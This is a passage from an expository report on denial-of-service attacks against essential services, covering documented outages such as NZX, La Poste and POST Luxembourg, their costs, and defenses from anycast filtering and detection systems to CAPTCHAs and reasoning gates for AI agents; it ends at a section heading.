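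The most important gap in these measurements is the effect on the victims. Cloudflare's totals count attacks that it mitigated, so by its own account most of them failed. They exclude attacks on unprotected sites, where outages are more likely. Academic counts have the same gap. Jonker and colleagues calculated that about 3 percent of websites ending in .com, .net or .org shared an address with an attack's target on an average day, and nearly 12 percent did on one day in March 2015. But a single address can serve millions of websites, some addresses belonged to protection companies, and the researchers did not test whether any of the sites had gone offline.

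Mandatory reporting could supply some of this information. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires operators of essential and important services to notify authorities of incidents that significantly affect their service. But Hiesgen and colleagues note that such rules do not usually require authorities to publish the information or share it with independent researchers, so researchers still rely largely on accounts of individual attacks.

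## Case reports: what attacks have done to essential services

Many people regard denial of service as a brief nuisance because the service comes back and no data is lost. Others think it can cause serious harm if it happens during a crisis or hits a provider that many services rely on.

Published accounts of outages can test these views, but they are a biased sample because victims rarely write up attacks that failed. La Poste Groupe, France's postal and banking company, writes in *Cyberattack on 22 December* (2025) that it regularly stops such attacks without its customers noticing, and the same page gives a day-by-day account of two that got through. Outages at small organizations also go unreported, so nobody can calculate what share of attacks succeed. Case reports can show how bad an outage gets and what makes it worse, but not how often outages happen.

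| Service | Date | Length of disruption | What users lost | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian government, banks and media | April–May 2007 | About three weeks, in waves | Websites and, at times, online banking | Most online banking inside Estonia |
| Boston Children's Hospital | April 2014 | At least two weeks | Internet services, including the donation page | The hospital stayed open |
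| Dyn, a DNS provider | October 21, 2016 | Several hours, in waves | Access to Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and other sites | The sites' own servers |
| New Zealand's stock exchange | August 2020 | All or part of five days | Trading and company announcements | The core trading platform |
| Belnet, Belgium's public-sector network | May 4, 2021 | Much of a day | Internet access for about 200 institutions | Systems that did not need Belnet |
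| Two Ukrainian state banks | February 15, 2022 | Several hours | Online and mobile banking | Most cash machines |
| POST Luxembourg | July 23, 2025 | More than three hours | Landlines, 4G, 5G and internet access | An overloaded 2G network |
| La Poste | December 22–26, 2025 | About two days for online banking, four for parcel tracking | Websites, online banking and parcel tracking | Deliveries, shop payments and cash machines |

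### A stock exchange that closed because its website failed

Attackers stopped trading on New Zealand's stock exchange without disabling its trading platform. According to *A faraway for most cyber attack renews financial market concerns*, an article from GARP, a professional association for risk managers, they flooded the exchange's website and the system that publishes listed companies' announcements with traffic. A stock market can't operate properly without those announcements, because some investors would be trading without news that others already had, so NZX, the company that runs the exchange, halted trading.

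Accounts differ slightly on how long the halt lasted. A review by New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority (FMA), quoted by FST Media (2021), describes a halt of approximately four days "with only intermittent periods of availability". GARP counts all or part of five days. Both can be right, since the market opened for part of the time.

NZX recovered by changing its procedure as well as improving its filtering. An independent review by the security company InPhySec, summarized by NZX (2020), found that NZX had halted trading voluntarily because it treated its website as one of its most critical systems. Once NZX had another arrangement for the website, it needed no further halts. It also moved many of its public-facing systems to the filtering company Akamai, according to iTnews' *Watchdog rips into NZX for repeated tech fails* (2021). The reports don't separate the effects of these two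 changes, but the first change shows that the exchange could trade without its normal website.

NZX and its regulator, the FMA, disagreed about whether the attacks were foreseeable. InPhySec called them among the most severe it knew of internationally and said they went beyond anything NZX could reasonably have forecast. The FMA replied that an attack large enough to take down the servers was at least possible and that NZX should have planned for it. According to iTnews, the FMA noted that a government cybersecurity agency had warned of such attacks in November 2019. The FMA has the better argument, because an exchange can plan for losing its website without predicting the size of the attack.

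The FMA also wrote that it had seen no other exchange disrupted as often or for as long. That comparison also covers nine significant technology incidents at NZX in March and April 2020, including at least one market outage. Customers' trading had reached six times its usual daily volume and overloaded parts of the exchange. NZX's reviewers found no connection between these incidents and the August attacks.

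The FMA's *Market Operator Obligations Review* (2021) repeats the finding that NZX had broken its legal obligations by not having sufficient technological resources. NZX disputed the FMA's view that a closed market was itself a breach, arguing that closure does not make a market unfair or disorderly. The FMA approved a plan of repairs in May 2021. Although the market had reopened within days, the repairs took more than a year, and FMA (2022) reported that NZX had completed them and was complying again.

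### A postal bank at Christmas

La Poste delivers France's mail and owns a bank, La Banque Postale, so one attack on its systems affected parcels and banking. On Monday, December 22, 2025, its online services became unreachable. Customers could still pay online if they confirmed the payment by text message. Cash machines, in-store card payments and the bank counters in post offices also worked.

Services recovered at different speeds. Online banking returned on December 23 with delays and was normal by the next morning. The call centers, which had also been hard to reach, recovered by noon that day. The main website was back by 4 p.m. on December 24, but parcel tracking did not work properly until December 26. La Poste said on the 24th that the attack was fluctuating and had lost intensity, so services may have recovered partly because the attackers eased off.

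La Poste kept delivering parcels, 5.5 million of them between Monday and Christmas Eve. Bloomberg Government's *Cyberattack Hits French Postal Service, Delaying Mail Deliveries* (2025) reported delays on the first day, and La Poste said that day that home delivery was "disrupted but is still operating". From the second day, the company described deliveries as normal. Most of this information comes from La Poste, which had an interest in reassuring its customers, but a large failure to deliver presents before Christmas would have been hard to hide.

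On January 1, a second attack again made the postal website and the bank's website and app hard to reach. La Poste reported several billion connection attempts per second from several million addresses. The company probably counted packets rather than complete web requests, since the highest published rate for such requests is far lower. According to La Poste Groupe (2026), the number of attacks on the company is fairly stable, but they are becoming more powerful.

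A pro-Russian group called NoName057(16) claimed responsibility for the December attack. Techzine's *Hackers disrupt French postal and banking services twice* (2026) reports that the Paris public prosecutor confirmed that the group made this claim, which does not establish that it carried out the attack.

For most customers, this case fits the view that denial of service is a nuisance. The attack lasted far longer than is typical, but people could still get cash and receive parcels because those services did not depend on the public website. The attack was worse for anyone who needed online banking on the first day and could not get to a post office.

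### Emergency calls in Luxembourg

Luxembourg's outage was shorter than La Poste's but more dangerous. POST, the state-owned telecommunications operator, lost its landline, 4G and 5G networks on the afternoon of July 23, 2025. Hundreds of thousands of residents may have been unable to call emergency services, according to The Record's *Huawei zero-day attack behind last year’s crash of Luxembourg's entire telecoms network* (2026). The Record's *Luxembourg probes reported attack on Huawei tech that caused nationwide telecoms outage* reports that the older 2G fallback network became overloaded. Electronic banking was also inaccessible.

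The Luxembourg government's *The crisis unit met following disruptions to POST's communication networks* (2025) reports that the disruption began at about 4:15 p.m. and that the two emergency numbers were fully accessible again by 8 p.m. It also praises the rescue service and police for measures to keep emergency help continuously available. Those measures may have helped some callers, but the emergency center received hundreds of additional calls once the network returned, which suggests that many people had been unable to get through. Alerts from the public warning system also reached POST's customers late.

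Neither the government's statement nor The Record's later investigation gives the number of urgent calls that failed or links the outage to a death or injury. The harm may have been small only by luck. Unlike a loss of parcel tracking, a three-hour loss of emergency calls is dangerous even if nobody happens to need an ambulance during it.

The government first called the incident a distributed attack, but POST later clarified that it was not a flood. Specially crafted traffic made Huawei routers restart repeatedly, which did more damage than most floods do. POST said this behavior was undocumented and had no fix at the time.

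The attack may not have been aimed at POST. The public prosecutor said the network had been relaying corrupted data that could be used to prepare an attack on another server, and that POST's systems stopped and rebooted instead of passing the data on. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had chosen POST as a target, and prosecutors have filed no charges. Ten months later, The Record could not establish whether Huawei had fully repaired the flaw or how many other operators were exposed. Huawei did not comment.

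### Hospitals

The best-documented attack on a US hospital took place in April 2014, when Martin Gottesfeld flooded the network of Boston Children's Hospital over a custody dispute involving a teenage patient. A court later sentenced him to more than ten years in prison. According to the US Department of Justice, the attack also knocked several neighboring hospitals off the internet, and it disrupted Boston Children's network for at least two weeks, interfering with daily operations and research. The response cost more than $300,000, and the hospital estimated that it lost a similar amount in donations because its fundraising page was down.

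An attack in Singapore on November 1, 2023, had milder effects. It took down public hospitals' websites and cut off staff's internet-based e-mail for about seven hours. Synapxe, the agency that runs the hospitals' technology, said the traffic got past an outside blocking service and overwhelmed a firewall. Patient records and other clinical systems ran on an internal network and stayed available.

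A hospital that keeps its records on site can therefore continue treating patients during a flood of traffic, but one that reaches its records, prescriptions or telephones over the public internet would lose more. These two cases don't show how common each arrangement is, and neither involved a flaw that crashed equipment inside the hospital.

### When many services share one provider

The attack on Dyn in 2016 made many unrelated websites unreachable at once, because they all relied on Dyn to answer their DNS queries. Attackers using the Mirai botnet overloaded Dyn's servers. Twitter and Netflix were still running, but many users could not reach them.

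The outage was uneven because computers store DNS answers for a limited time. A user whose internet provider had recently looked up a site could still reach it until the stored answer expired. The provider's server then had to query Dyn again, and it retried when it got no reply. Dyn later reported that these legitimate retries had added heavily to the traffic that overwhelmed it.

Dyn was a shared dependency, meaning a provider whose failure takes down many services, even unrelated ones. The risk is easy to overlook because each customer sees only its own contract. A bank and a hospital may each have a reliable service and a capable security team, yet fail at the same time because both buy DNS from the same company. If a site uses two independent DNS providers, an attacker has to disable both to make it unreachable this way.

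In 2020, Aqsa Kashaf and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured such dependencies among the 100,000 most popular websites. They studied three kinds of outside provider: DNS companies, content delivery networks (which store copies of pages near users and often filter attacks) and certificate authorities (which vouch for a site's identity). Of the sites, 89 percent critically depended on at least one outside provider, meaning that provider's failure could disrupt the site. For each kind of service, the three largest providers could affect between 50 and 70 percent of the sites. Dependence had risen slightly since 2016, so the Dyn outage had not led most sites to arrange a second provider.

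These figures describe popular websites rather than essential services, and they are six years old. They also describe what would happen if a provider failed, and a large provider is much less likely to fail than a single website. Large providers spread their servers across many locations, so an attack can overwhelm some servers while the rest keep answering.

A small site that moves behind a large filtering company becomes much harder to flood, but it then depends on that company and goes down whenever the company does. On November 18, 2025, a faulty configuration file at Cloudflare, which protects more than a fifth of the web, disrupted many sites for several hours, including ChatGPT and X. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a very large attack. The outage shows how far a failure at such a company spreads, but it is poor evidence that a flood could cause one, because the same network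 absorbed the record flood that month.

Belnet's customers depended on it more directly, because it supplied their internet connections. The attack on Belnet in May 2021 cut off Belgian government bodies and universities at the same time, and parliament had to cancel some committee meetings because members could not take part online. Without attacking Belnet, an attacker would have had to overload about 200 institutions separately to get the same result.

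Attackers' intentions are a poor guide to how far an outage will spread. According to the US Department of Justice, the people who attacked Dyn were trying to take Sony's PlayStation gaming network offline. In Luxembourg, the data that disabled a national network may have been headed elsewhere. Two of the widest outages in the table therefore affected many people the attackers probably had no interest in harming.

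### Attacks during political crises

Attacks on Estonian websites began in April 2007, amid riots over the government's decision to move a Soviet war memorial out of the center of Tallinn, and continued in waves for about three weeks. Banks and public bodies blocked much of the traffic from abroad, which kept services available to many people in Estonia but cut off users elsewhere. The New York Times reported that Hansabank, the country's largest bank, had to close its online service for more than an hour.

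In February 2022, nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion, an attack on Ukrainian banks disrupted online payments and banking apps for customers of PrivatBank and Oschadbank. The defense ministry's website also went down. The banks restored service within hours. Some Ukrainians received text messages falsely claiming that cash machines had stopped working, which suggests that the attackers wanted to cause alarm as well as delay payments. Nobody has measured how much alarm the messages caused. The British government later judged that Russian military intelligence was almost certainly involved in the attack.

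A more recent wave followed the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *Retaliatory Hacktivist DDoS Activity Following Operation Epic Fury/Roaring Lion* (2026), an advisory from Radware, which sells protection against attacks, counts 149 claimed attacks on 110 organizations in 16 countries over three days. Hacktivists, who attack computer systems for political reasons, posted the claims on the messaging service Telegram. The first claim came less than nine hours after the strikes began. Three groups made about three-quarters of the claims, and nearly half of the organizations named were government bodies.

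Attackers' claims are not evidence of outages, because groups gain attention by announcing attacks whether or not anyone lost service. Radware checked each claim against reports from Check-Host, a website that tests whether other sites respond, but warns that a failed test is not enough to show an effect on the target. For example, a site may block foreign visitors during an attack and so fail a test run from another country, while local users can still reach it. Radware therefore treats the claims as evidence of what the groups wanted to attack and does not estimate how many attacks worked.

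The total also overstates the response to the war. Only 107 of the 149 claims concerned the Middle East. Another 34 concerned Europe. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) made most of those, and Radware describes the activity there as relatively routine. Claims about the Middle East did rise quickly, from 24 on the first day to 31 on the second and 52 on the third.

Cloudflare's measurements give only weak support for a sudden wave of attacks. The company links the war to a jump in attacks on government, which rose from 29th to 9th among sectors ranked by the malicious web requests they received. But that rise was between the first and second quarters of 2026, and the first quarter included the whole month after the strikes began. If the early claims had involved very large attacks on Cloudflare's government customers, the sector should have ranked higher in the first quarter. The claimed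 attacks may have been small or aimed at sites that Cloudflare doesn't protect.

These cases show that political crises attract attacks, but they are weak evidence that the timing makes the harm much worse. Estonia's banks lost service for short periods, Ukraine's recovered within hours, and no outages have been confirmed from the attacks claimed in 2026. There is stronger evidence that attacks on shared providers cause serious harm, because Dyn, Belnet and POST each failed and many users lost service as a result. None of the cases in the table involved an attack that cut off emergency calls during a flood or a bombardment. Such an attack could be far worse than any of them, since more people would need help and other networks would already be busy.

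### What the outages cost

Published loss figures vary widely and cover different kinds of losses. Some victims of the four botnets that US authorities disrupted in 2026 reported losses and repair expenses in the tens of thousands of dollars, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks*. Boston Children's Hospital lost more than $600,000, counting both response costs and missing donations. The New York Times put Hansabank's losses in 2007 at $1 million at least.

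Multiplying the botnet victims' losses by the number of attacks would not reliably estimate the total damage. Court documents attribute more than 316,000 attack commands to the four botnets, which at $10,000 each would come to more than $3 billion. But only some victims reported losses of that size, and many commands may have had no noticeable effect. Victims who report losses to the police are also likely to be those who lost the most.

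National outages probably cost more in total because they affect more people, but the estimates are poor. Even a victim that publishes its accounts, such as NZX, may not give a usable figure. NZX (2020) later told investors that carrying out its reviewers' recommendations would raise its ongoing technology costs, without saying by how much, and that it would probably recover some of the money from customers. Those recommendations also covered the unrelated failures in March and April, so a total would have included the cost of repairing older weaknesses. NZX left its 2020 earnings guidance unchanged, which suggests that its own immediate loss was small.

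NZX's accounts also omit what its users lost. An investor who could not sell shares for four days may have lost or gained money, depending on how the price moved. Many delayed trades and payments go through later, so their full value is not lost. According to iTnews, the International Monetary Fund worried that a halt like NZX's could damage confidence and lead investors to withdraw their money, but this was a warning rather than a measurement of harm.

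Estimates of the cost of a bank outage depend heavily on assumptions about the bank's customers. If 1 million customers each lose half an hour, and an hour of their time is worth €10, the cost is €5 million. If only one in ten tried to log in, it is €500,000. Neither figure includes the losses from a missed rent payment or a shop's failure to pay a supplier, which could be much larger than €5 per customer.

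Money is an even worse measure of the harm in Luxembourg. A telecommunications company might pay little in refunds for three hours without telephone service, even though someone could die because a single call for an ambulance failed. Estimating that harm would require knowing how many urgent calls failed and what happened to the people who made them.

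## Defending a service under attack

Most denial-of-service attacks fail because someone discards the traffic before it exhausts a link or server. A packet sent from an infected television to a ministry's website may pass through a protection company's nearest site, an internet exchange and a filtering center before it reaches the ministry's own equipment. Capacity shrinks along the way, from terabits per second in the large networks to perhaps 10 gigabits per second on the ministry's link, so defenders have to remove large floods early. Requests that resemble those of ordinary users are harder to recognize, and sometimes only the server has enough information to identify them.

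### Spreading traffic over many sites

The address of a protected website usually leads to a protection company rather than to the website's own server. The company uses anycast, announcing the same IP address from data centers in many cities, and routers send each packet to the one with the shortest route. Attack traffic from a television in Brazil and one in South Korea therefore reaches different data centers. An attacker whose devices are spread over many countries can't easily direct all their traffic to one data center, and overloading the one in Brazil doesn't affect users in South Korea.

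Cloudflare says its network, which has sites in more than 330 cities, has a capacity of 500 terabits per second (Tbps). The record attack of 31.4 Tbps would use about 6 percent of that. A hospital or ministry with a 10-gigabit connection would need 3,140 times its capacity just to receive the same attack. It could not justify buying that much, because nearly all of it would sit unused nearly all the time. A protection company can justify it because its customers share the spare capacity and few are under heavy attack at once.

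A 10-gigabit link with good filtering has room for most attacks, since about 98 percent of network-layer attacks stay under 1 gigabit per second. But the remaining 2 percent still came to about 364,000 attacks on Cloudflare's customers in the third quarter of 2026.

A network with enough total capacity to absorb an attack can still be overloaded at some sites, because the traffic arrives unevenly. Cloudflare's 500 Tbps of capacity averages about 1.5 Tbps per city. If the record 31.4 Tbps flood had been spread evenly, each city would have received about 95 gigabits per second, which is easy to absorb. But in the second quarter of 2026, 21.4 percent of the attack requests that Cloudflare filtered came from Brazil. If the same share of the record flood had come from there, Brazilian sites would have received about 6.7 Tbps, more than four average cities can carry. An operator can withdraw the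 address from an overloaded site, but neighboring sites then have to absorb its traffic.

### Discarding traffic upstream

A network without such a company in front of it can ask its internet provider or an internet exchange to drop attack traffic before it fills the network's own link. The crudest method is blackholing, in which upstream routers discard everything sent to the victim's address. It works quickly and protects everyone else on the link, but it also cuts off the victim's legitimate users, which is the outage the attacker wanted. Blackholing is sensible when a flood aimed at one school threatens a link that 200 institutions share, but it is a poor choice for an emergency service.

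Flowspec is a system for sending routers filtering rules that are narrower than blackholing, such as a rule that discards DNS replies addressed to a web server that never sends DNS queries. *On the Potential of BGP Flowspec for DDoS* measured how much legitimate traffic blackholing discards that Flowspec would have spared. The paper reports its figures as a lower bound, because a large flood can crowd out legitimate traffic before anyone can count it. However, routers can hold only a limited number of Flowspec rules, and these rules cannot distinguish a bot's web request from a customer's.

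Scrubbing centers examine traffic more closely. When an attack begins, the victim's network changes its route announcements so that traffic for the attacked addresses goes to the center. The center filters out attack traffic and sends the rest on to the victim. Because the detour costs money and delays legitimate users, many networks use it only during attacks and only for the targeted addresses. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *NetRadar* that a defender who can't tell which servers are under attack has to divert traffic for healthy ones too.

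Some scrubbing takes place at internet exchanges. An exchange that carries only a small part of a flood may not recognize it, so *United We Stand*, by Wagner, Kopp and colleagues, examines what exchanges would gain by sharing information about attacks. DE-CIX, an exchange operator that employs several of the researchers, reports that sharing could let exchanges drop 90 percent more attack traffic locally in the best case. The study covers only amplification attacks.

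### Detecting attacks within seconds

Defense has to be automatic because people are too slow. The record attack lasted 35 seconds, and an engineer could hardly read an alert in that time, let alone choose a filter. Large attacks also grow quickly. *DDoS Detection at the Scale of One Hundred Tbps* (Xiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one against the data centers of the Chinese technology company Tencent that passed 900 gigabits per second within three seconds.

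Even automatic systems can be too slow. Many internet providers detect attacks from flow records, which summarize who sent how much traffic to whom. *FlowSentry* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that routers collect these records over a period before analyzing them, which delays detection. *Xatu* (Xu, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2022) tested a machine-learning system on a large provider's traffic and estimated that it would cut a commercial defense's median detection delay by 9.5 minutes. A defense that could be that much faster is too slow for most current attacks, since about 96 percent end within ten minutes.

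Tencent's system, Canopy, takes about one second. Optical splitters copy the traffic entering the data centers, programmable switches reduce each packet to the details needed for detection, and a cluster of servers analyzes them. If the servers find an attack, they alert the network, which blocks or limits the traffic.

The simplest way to divide the work is to send all packets for one address to the same receiver, which makes them easy to count. But a single huge flow then overwhelms one receiver while others sit idle. In a test, a server using this method with 32 receivers lost about 20 percent of packets at 10 gigabits per second and nearly 90 percent at 80. Canopy, which spreads such flows over many receivers, lost none.

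Lost packets can hide an attack from the defender. While Tencent was running Canopy alongside its older system, a configuration error sent some traffic in a loop. Canopy measured 1.5 Tbps and triggered a block within two seconds. The older system registered an increase of only 80 Gbps and raised no alarm. There was no attack, so Canopy's alarm was technically false, but the block was useful. Xiao and colleagues report that complaints about undetected attacks fell from an average of fewer than ten a month to zero, but they don't give a false alarm rate.

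Machine learning helps defenders decide whether unusual traffic is an attack. A fixed threshold is based only on traffic volume, which can also surge for legitimate reasons. Xiao and colleagues show an address whose traffic rose sharply at about 10 a.m. A fixed threshold would have raised an alarm, but the number and locations of the senders did not fit a botnet, so there was no attack. A trained model can use many such features together, including packet sizes and the time between packets.

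Some models learn from labeled examples of attacks, while others learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. In *IXP Scrubber*, Wichtlhuber, Strehle and colleagues (2022) found a practical source of labeled examples in the traffic that networks had asked exchanges to blackhole. They evaluated their model on data from five exchanges over periods of up to two years, a much harder test than a single recording of traffic.

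### False alarms and thinly spread attacks

Even a detector with a low error rate raises many false alarms, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic. Suppose 1,000 of a million flows (a flow is the traffic of one connection) belong to an attack. A detector that catches all 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.6 percent of the others raises about 7,000 alarms, of which only 14 percent are correct.

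*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) reports that a detector making 340 decisions per second produced about 7,400 false alerts an hour on a public set of test traffic. A stricter setting reduced this to 313 an hour and missed only 0.11 percent of attack flows. Operators can reduce the number of alerts further by grouping those that involve the same sender or occur at the same time.

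Attackers can also stay below detection thresholds by spreading traffic over many addresses in one network, which engineers call carpet bombing. A Netscout engineer quoted by ITWeb gave the example of 100 gigabits per second directed at 1,000 machines. Each machine receives only 100 megabits per second, which most detection systems would ignore, but the link they share has to carry all 100 gigabits per second.

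Pan and colleagues tested five detectors on three such attacks. They rebuilt a flood from a two-second recording of a real attack on a cloud provider, and they simulated two attacks that sent each server only a little traffic. One of the simulated attacks used web requests and the other used ordinary file downloads. The table gives accuracy, the share of all packets a detector classified correctly. For the web-request attack, it also gives precision, the share of flagged packets that belonged to the attack.

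| Detector | Flood: accuracy | Web requests: accuracy | Web requests: precision | Downloads: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 99.28% | 53.04% | 53.41% | 54.23% |
| Kitsune | 99.95% | 63.22% | 34.70% | 89.86% |
| Flowlens | 99.99% | 92.90% | 94.92% | 90.31% |
| Whisper | 99.69% | 92.77% | 95.34% | 86.63% |
| NetRadar | 99.79% | 96.28% | 96.98% | 94.78% |

All five systems detected the flood almost perfectly. On the thinly spread web requests, nearly half the packets that Lemon flagged were legitimate, compared with about 3 percent for NetRadar, the researchers' own system. NetRadar does better because it also uses information from the servers, such as which files visitors request, and looks for similar changes on many servers at once. This works as long as a botnet sends similar traffic to each server. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced attacker could use deep learning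 to vary the traffic, but write that current attacks use existing methods.

All five detectors would probably perform worse on real networks. Pan and colleagues duplicated legitimate traffic from a research data set to fill 120 seconds, then trained the detectors on the first 90 seconds and tested them on the last 30. *Distributed Pulse-Wave Simulator for DDoS Dataset Generation* (2025) warns that models tuned in one environment often fail in real incidents.

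*SweepSketch* (2026) presents another detector for carpet bombing and includes a test on harmless traffic alone, so every alarm was false. Over about eight hours, the detector merged 1,164 raw alarms into 10 episodes, or 1.24 an hour. All 10 involved the same block of addresses, out of 5,712 active blocks. If each episode had triggered scrubbing, that block's users would have had their traffic diverted unnecessarily about 30 times a day.

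### Defenses at the server

SYN cookies protect a server's table of half-open connections. Instead of storing an entry for each connection request, the server computes a number from the sender's address, the time and a secret key, and sends it in its reply. A genuine client returns that number plus one in the third handshake message, and the server checks it by repeating the calculation. A sender with a false address never receives the number and has to guess it. In the classic design, 24 bits of the number depend on the secret, so a blind guess succeeds about once in 17 million tries. SYN cookies do not stop infected devices that use their true addresses and complete the handshake.

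A protection company can cache a website's pages, which means it answers requests from stored copies and the website's own server handles only the requests that need a fresh response. A page listing a clinic's opening hours can stay available this way through a huge number of requests. Stored copies can't handle logins, payments or searches, which are often the functions that make a service essential.

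Rate limits cap how many requests each sender can make. If a server can complete 8 archive searches per second and the limit is one search per minute per address, 480 devices can use up its entire capacity without breaking the limit, and a million devices could send more than 16,000 searches per second. A much stricter limit would block legitimate users, because everyone in a hospital or on a mobile network may share one address. The operator can instead cap the total number of searches or switch searching off during the attack, so the rest of the site keeps working.

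### CAPTCHAs and AI agents

A website can also require visitors to prove that they are human, or that their computer has done some work, before it handles a request that takes a lot of computation. In a proof-of-work challenge, the visitor's computer has to find a number that passes a mathematical test. If each guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2^k, finding the number takes 2^k guesses on average, but the website can check it with a single calculation. This slows down an attacker with one machine but is less effective against a botnet, whose operator doesn't pay for the infected devices' computing time. A challenge hard enough to hinder a botnet would also burden people with old phones.

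A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial solving services and eight AI agents that operate web browsers against four widely deployed defenses on the researchers' own websites. The solving services succeeded 100 percent of the time against puzzles but averaged only 23 percent against reCaptcha v3, which shows no puzzle and scores each visitor in the background. The AI agents' success depended mainly on whether the defense treated their browser and account as trusted. When it did, the defense added no measurable cost per attempt.

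These results are more worrying for fraud than for floods. Ousat and colleagues model an attacker who wants to log in, submit forms or copy pages, and who can profit from each success. A flood needs far more requests. The solving services charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 puzzles. At $1 per 1,000, solving 10,000 puzzles per second would cost $36,000 an hour, which few booter customers would pay. But the cost falls sharply if one solved puzzle admits thousands of requests, so websites also need to limit what a visitor can do after solving one. Solving puzzles would also add almost nothing to the cost of an attack that needs only a few well-chosen requests.

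AI agents can also solve many puzzles without outside help. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten types of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 percent. For eight of the types, the researchers also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags fitted a genuine attempt at the puzzle. With that check, Claude Opus 4.6's score on those types fell from 88 to 23.8 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 45 percent. How a visitor solves a puzzle therefore seems to distinguish people from agents better than the answer does, although the study did not reproduce the full checks of a commercial defense.

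New CAPTCHA designs can restore the gap between people and AI agents for a while. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026), people solved 98.8 percent of newly designed puzzles on the first attempt, while the best agent solved 5.9 percent. Companies have since released stronger models than the ones tested. Even an agent that solves 5.9 percent of puzzles would get through after about 17 attempts on average, unless the website limits attempts. CAPTCHAs can still make automated access slower and more expensive, but a website can no longer assume that whoever passes one is a person.

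### Reasoning gates

*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring AI agents to do computation to gain access, rather than trying to keep them out. Its reasoning gates are word puzzles in plain text. Each clue has a one-word answer, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. In an easy example with five clues, the hidden word is "isles". The first clue describes an ancient epic about Troy, and its answer is "Iliad". Harder puzzles have more clues from more fields. A language model has to generate many tokens to solve a puzzle, which takes time and costs its operator money.

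The website generates the puzzles in advance with a relatively cheap model and stores the solutions, so checking an answer takes almost no work. It also chooses how many puzzles to set and how many the agent must solve. In the comparison most favorable to the website, OpenAI's o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to generate the puzzles and DeepSeek R1 used about 46,000 to solve them, a ratio Kumar and colleagues report as 9.2. The average ratio was 6.4 for models that reason at length and 5.2 for others.

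The gates do the opposite of a CAPTCHA, because agents pass and people usually fail. Agents passed all ten attempts in every setup, taking two and a half to five minutes through a web page and 30 seconds or less through a direct software connection. Human volunteers succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts without internet access and 6 of 10 with it, and they took about 11 minutes. Kumar and colleagues regard the difficulty for people as an advantage because an attacker can't hire cheap workers to solve the puzzles. But the website needs another entrance for people, such as a login, and a malicious agent could try to use that instead.

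The costs are also a problem for the defender. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the 46,000 tokens an AI agent uses per visit would cost about 9 cents, which would make a large flood very expensive. The 4,900 tokens used to generate a puzzle would cost about 1 cent, so a website would spend nearly $10,000 a day generating new puzzles for a million visits. It could save money by reusing puzzles, but attackers could then collect the answers. Kumar and colleagues concede that the costs are higher than they would like and expect large companies to offer the gates as a service.

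The favorable ratio also depends on the attacker trying to solve the puzzles. A botnet of televisions doesn't run a language model and can overload a link without getting past any gate. Reasoning gates could therefore limit overuse by AI agents, including agents whose users mean no harm, but services would still need to filter ordinary floods.

### Relying on a few large companies

A protection company can filter only the traffic that passes through it. A hospital may route its website's traffic through one but leave its e-mail, remote access and internet telephones on its own connection. A flood on that connection can then disable all of them, and the website too if its server is in the same building. To prevent this, someone has to identify every system that depends on the connection and arrange protection for each. Price is not always an obstacle, since Cloudflare includes unmetered denial-of-service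 protection for every service on its network at no extra charge.

Services that join a large provider become vulnerable to its failures, as the Dyn and Cloudflare outages showed. Suppose 100 public services would each lose 10 hours a year to attacks if they defended themselves separately, and a shared provider prevents those outages but fails for 4 hours a year. Each service is then down for 6 fewer hours a year, but all 100 are down at the same time, so people can't use one service in place of another and every help line is busy.

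Relying on one protection company still makes sense for most public websites, because they could not withstand even a moderate flood of traffic alone, and a few hours without a tax form do little harm. The case is weaker for emergency calls or hospital prescriptions, because users may need an alternative just when everything else is down. Those services should have a second route that doesn't depend on the same company.

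### Keeping essential services running

Using a second DNS provider is one of the simpler precautions. If two providers each fail for 4 hours a year and their failures are independent, they will be down together for an average of only about 7 seconds a year. The real figure will be higher, because both may rent servers from the same cloud company, or an attacker may flood both. The operator also has to keep identical records at both providers and add the second one before an attack, since a change can take hours to reach users whose internet providers have stored the old answers.

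Other precautions involve staff and procedures rather than networks. New Zealand's stock exchange could trade without its usual website once it had another way to publish announcements. A hospital can similarly rely on printed medication lists and contact numbers if staff update them and practice using them.

Telephones are a common fallback, but they work only if there are enough people to answer them. If 50,000 people use a benefits website each day and a tenth of them call when it fails, five-minute calls would add up to 25,000 minutes of work. That would occupy 52 people for a full eight-hour day, even if the calls arrived evenly. La Poste's call centers were hard to reach during the attack of December 2025, and Luxembourg's old 2G network became overloaded when the newer ones failed. Internet telephones that share the website's connection can fail in the same flood.

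Official guidance covers many of these steps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to plan how a service can drop functions gradually, how administrators will keep access to it during an attack and what will replace it if it fails. CISA's 2024 guide recommends a protection service, backup systems and a rehearsed response plan. It also recommends CAPTCHAs to separate people from bots, though that advice now needs qualification.

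A public body can't afford a fallback for every website and rarely needs one. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reported in 2025 that only about 2 percent of the hacktivist incidents it had recorded, most of them denial-of-service attacks, disrupted a service. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is therefore right to advise federal agencies to set priorities by how much an outage would harm their mission. An agency that follows this advice would pay for a staffed telephone line for urgent medical or benefit payments before a second host for its press releases.

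## Reducing attack capacity at its source

Filtering protects a victim but leaves the attacker's machines ready for the next attack. To reduce the supply of attack traffic, internet providers can drop packets with false sender addresses, and the owners of open servers can stop those servers from amplifying attacks. Governments can require safer devices, and police can seize the servers and domains used to run botnets and booters. These measures would constrain floods launched by an AI system as much as those launched by a person.

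### Filtering false sender addresses

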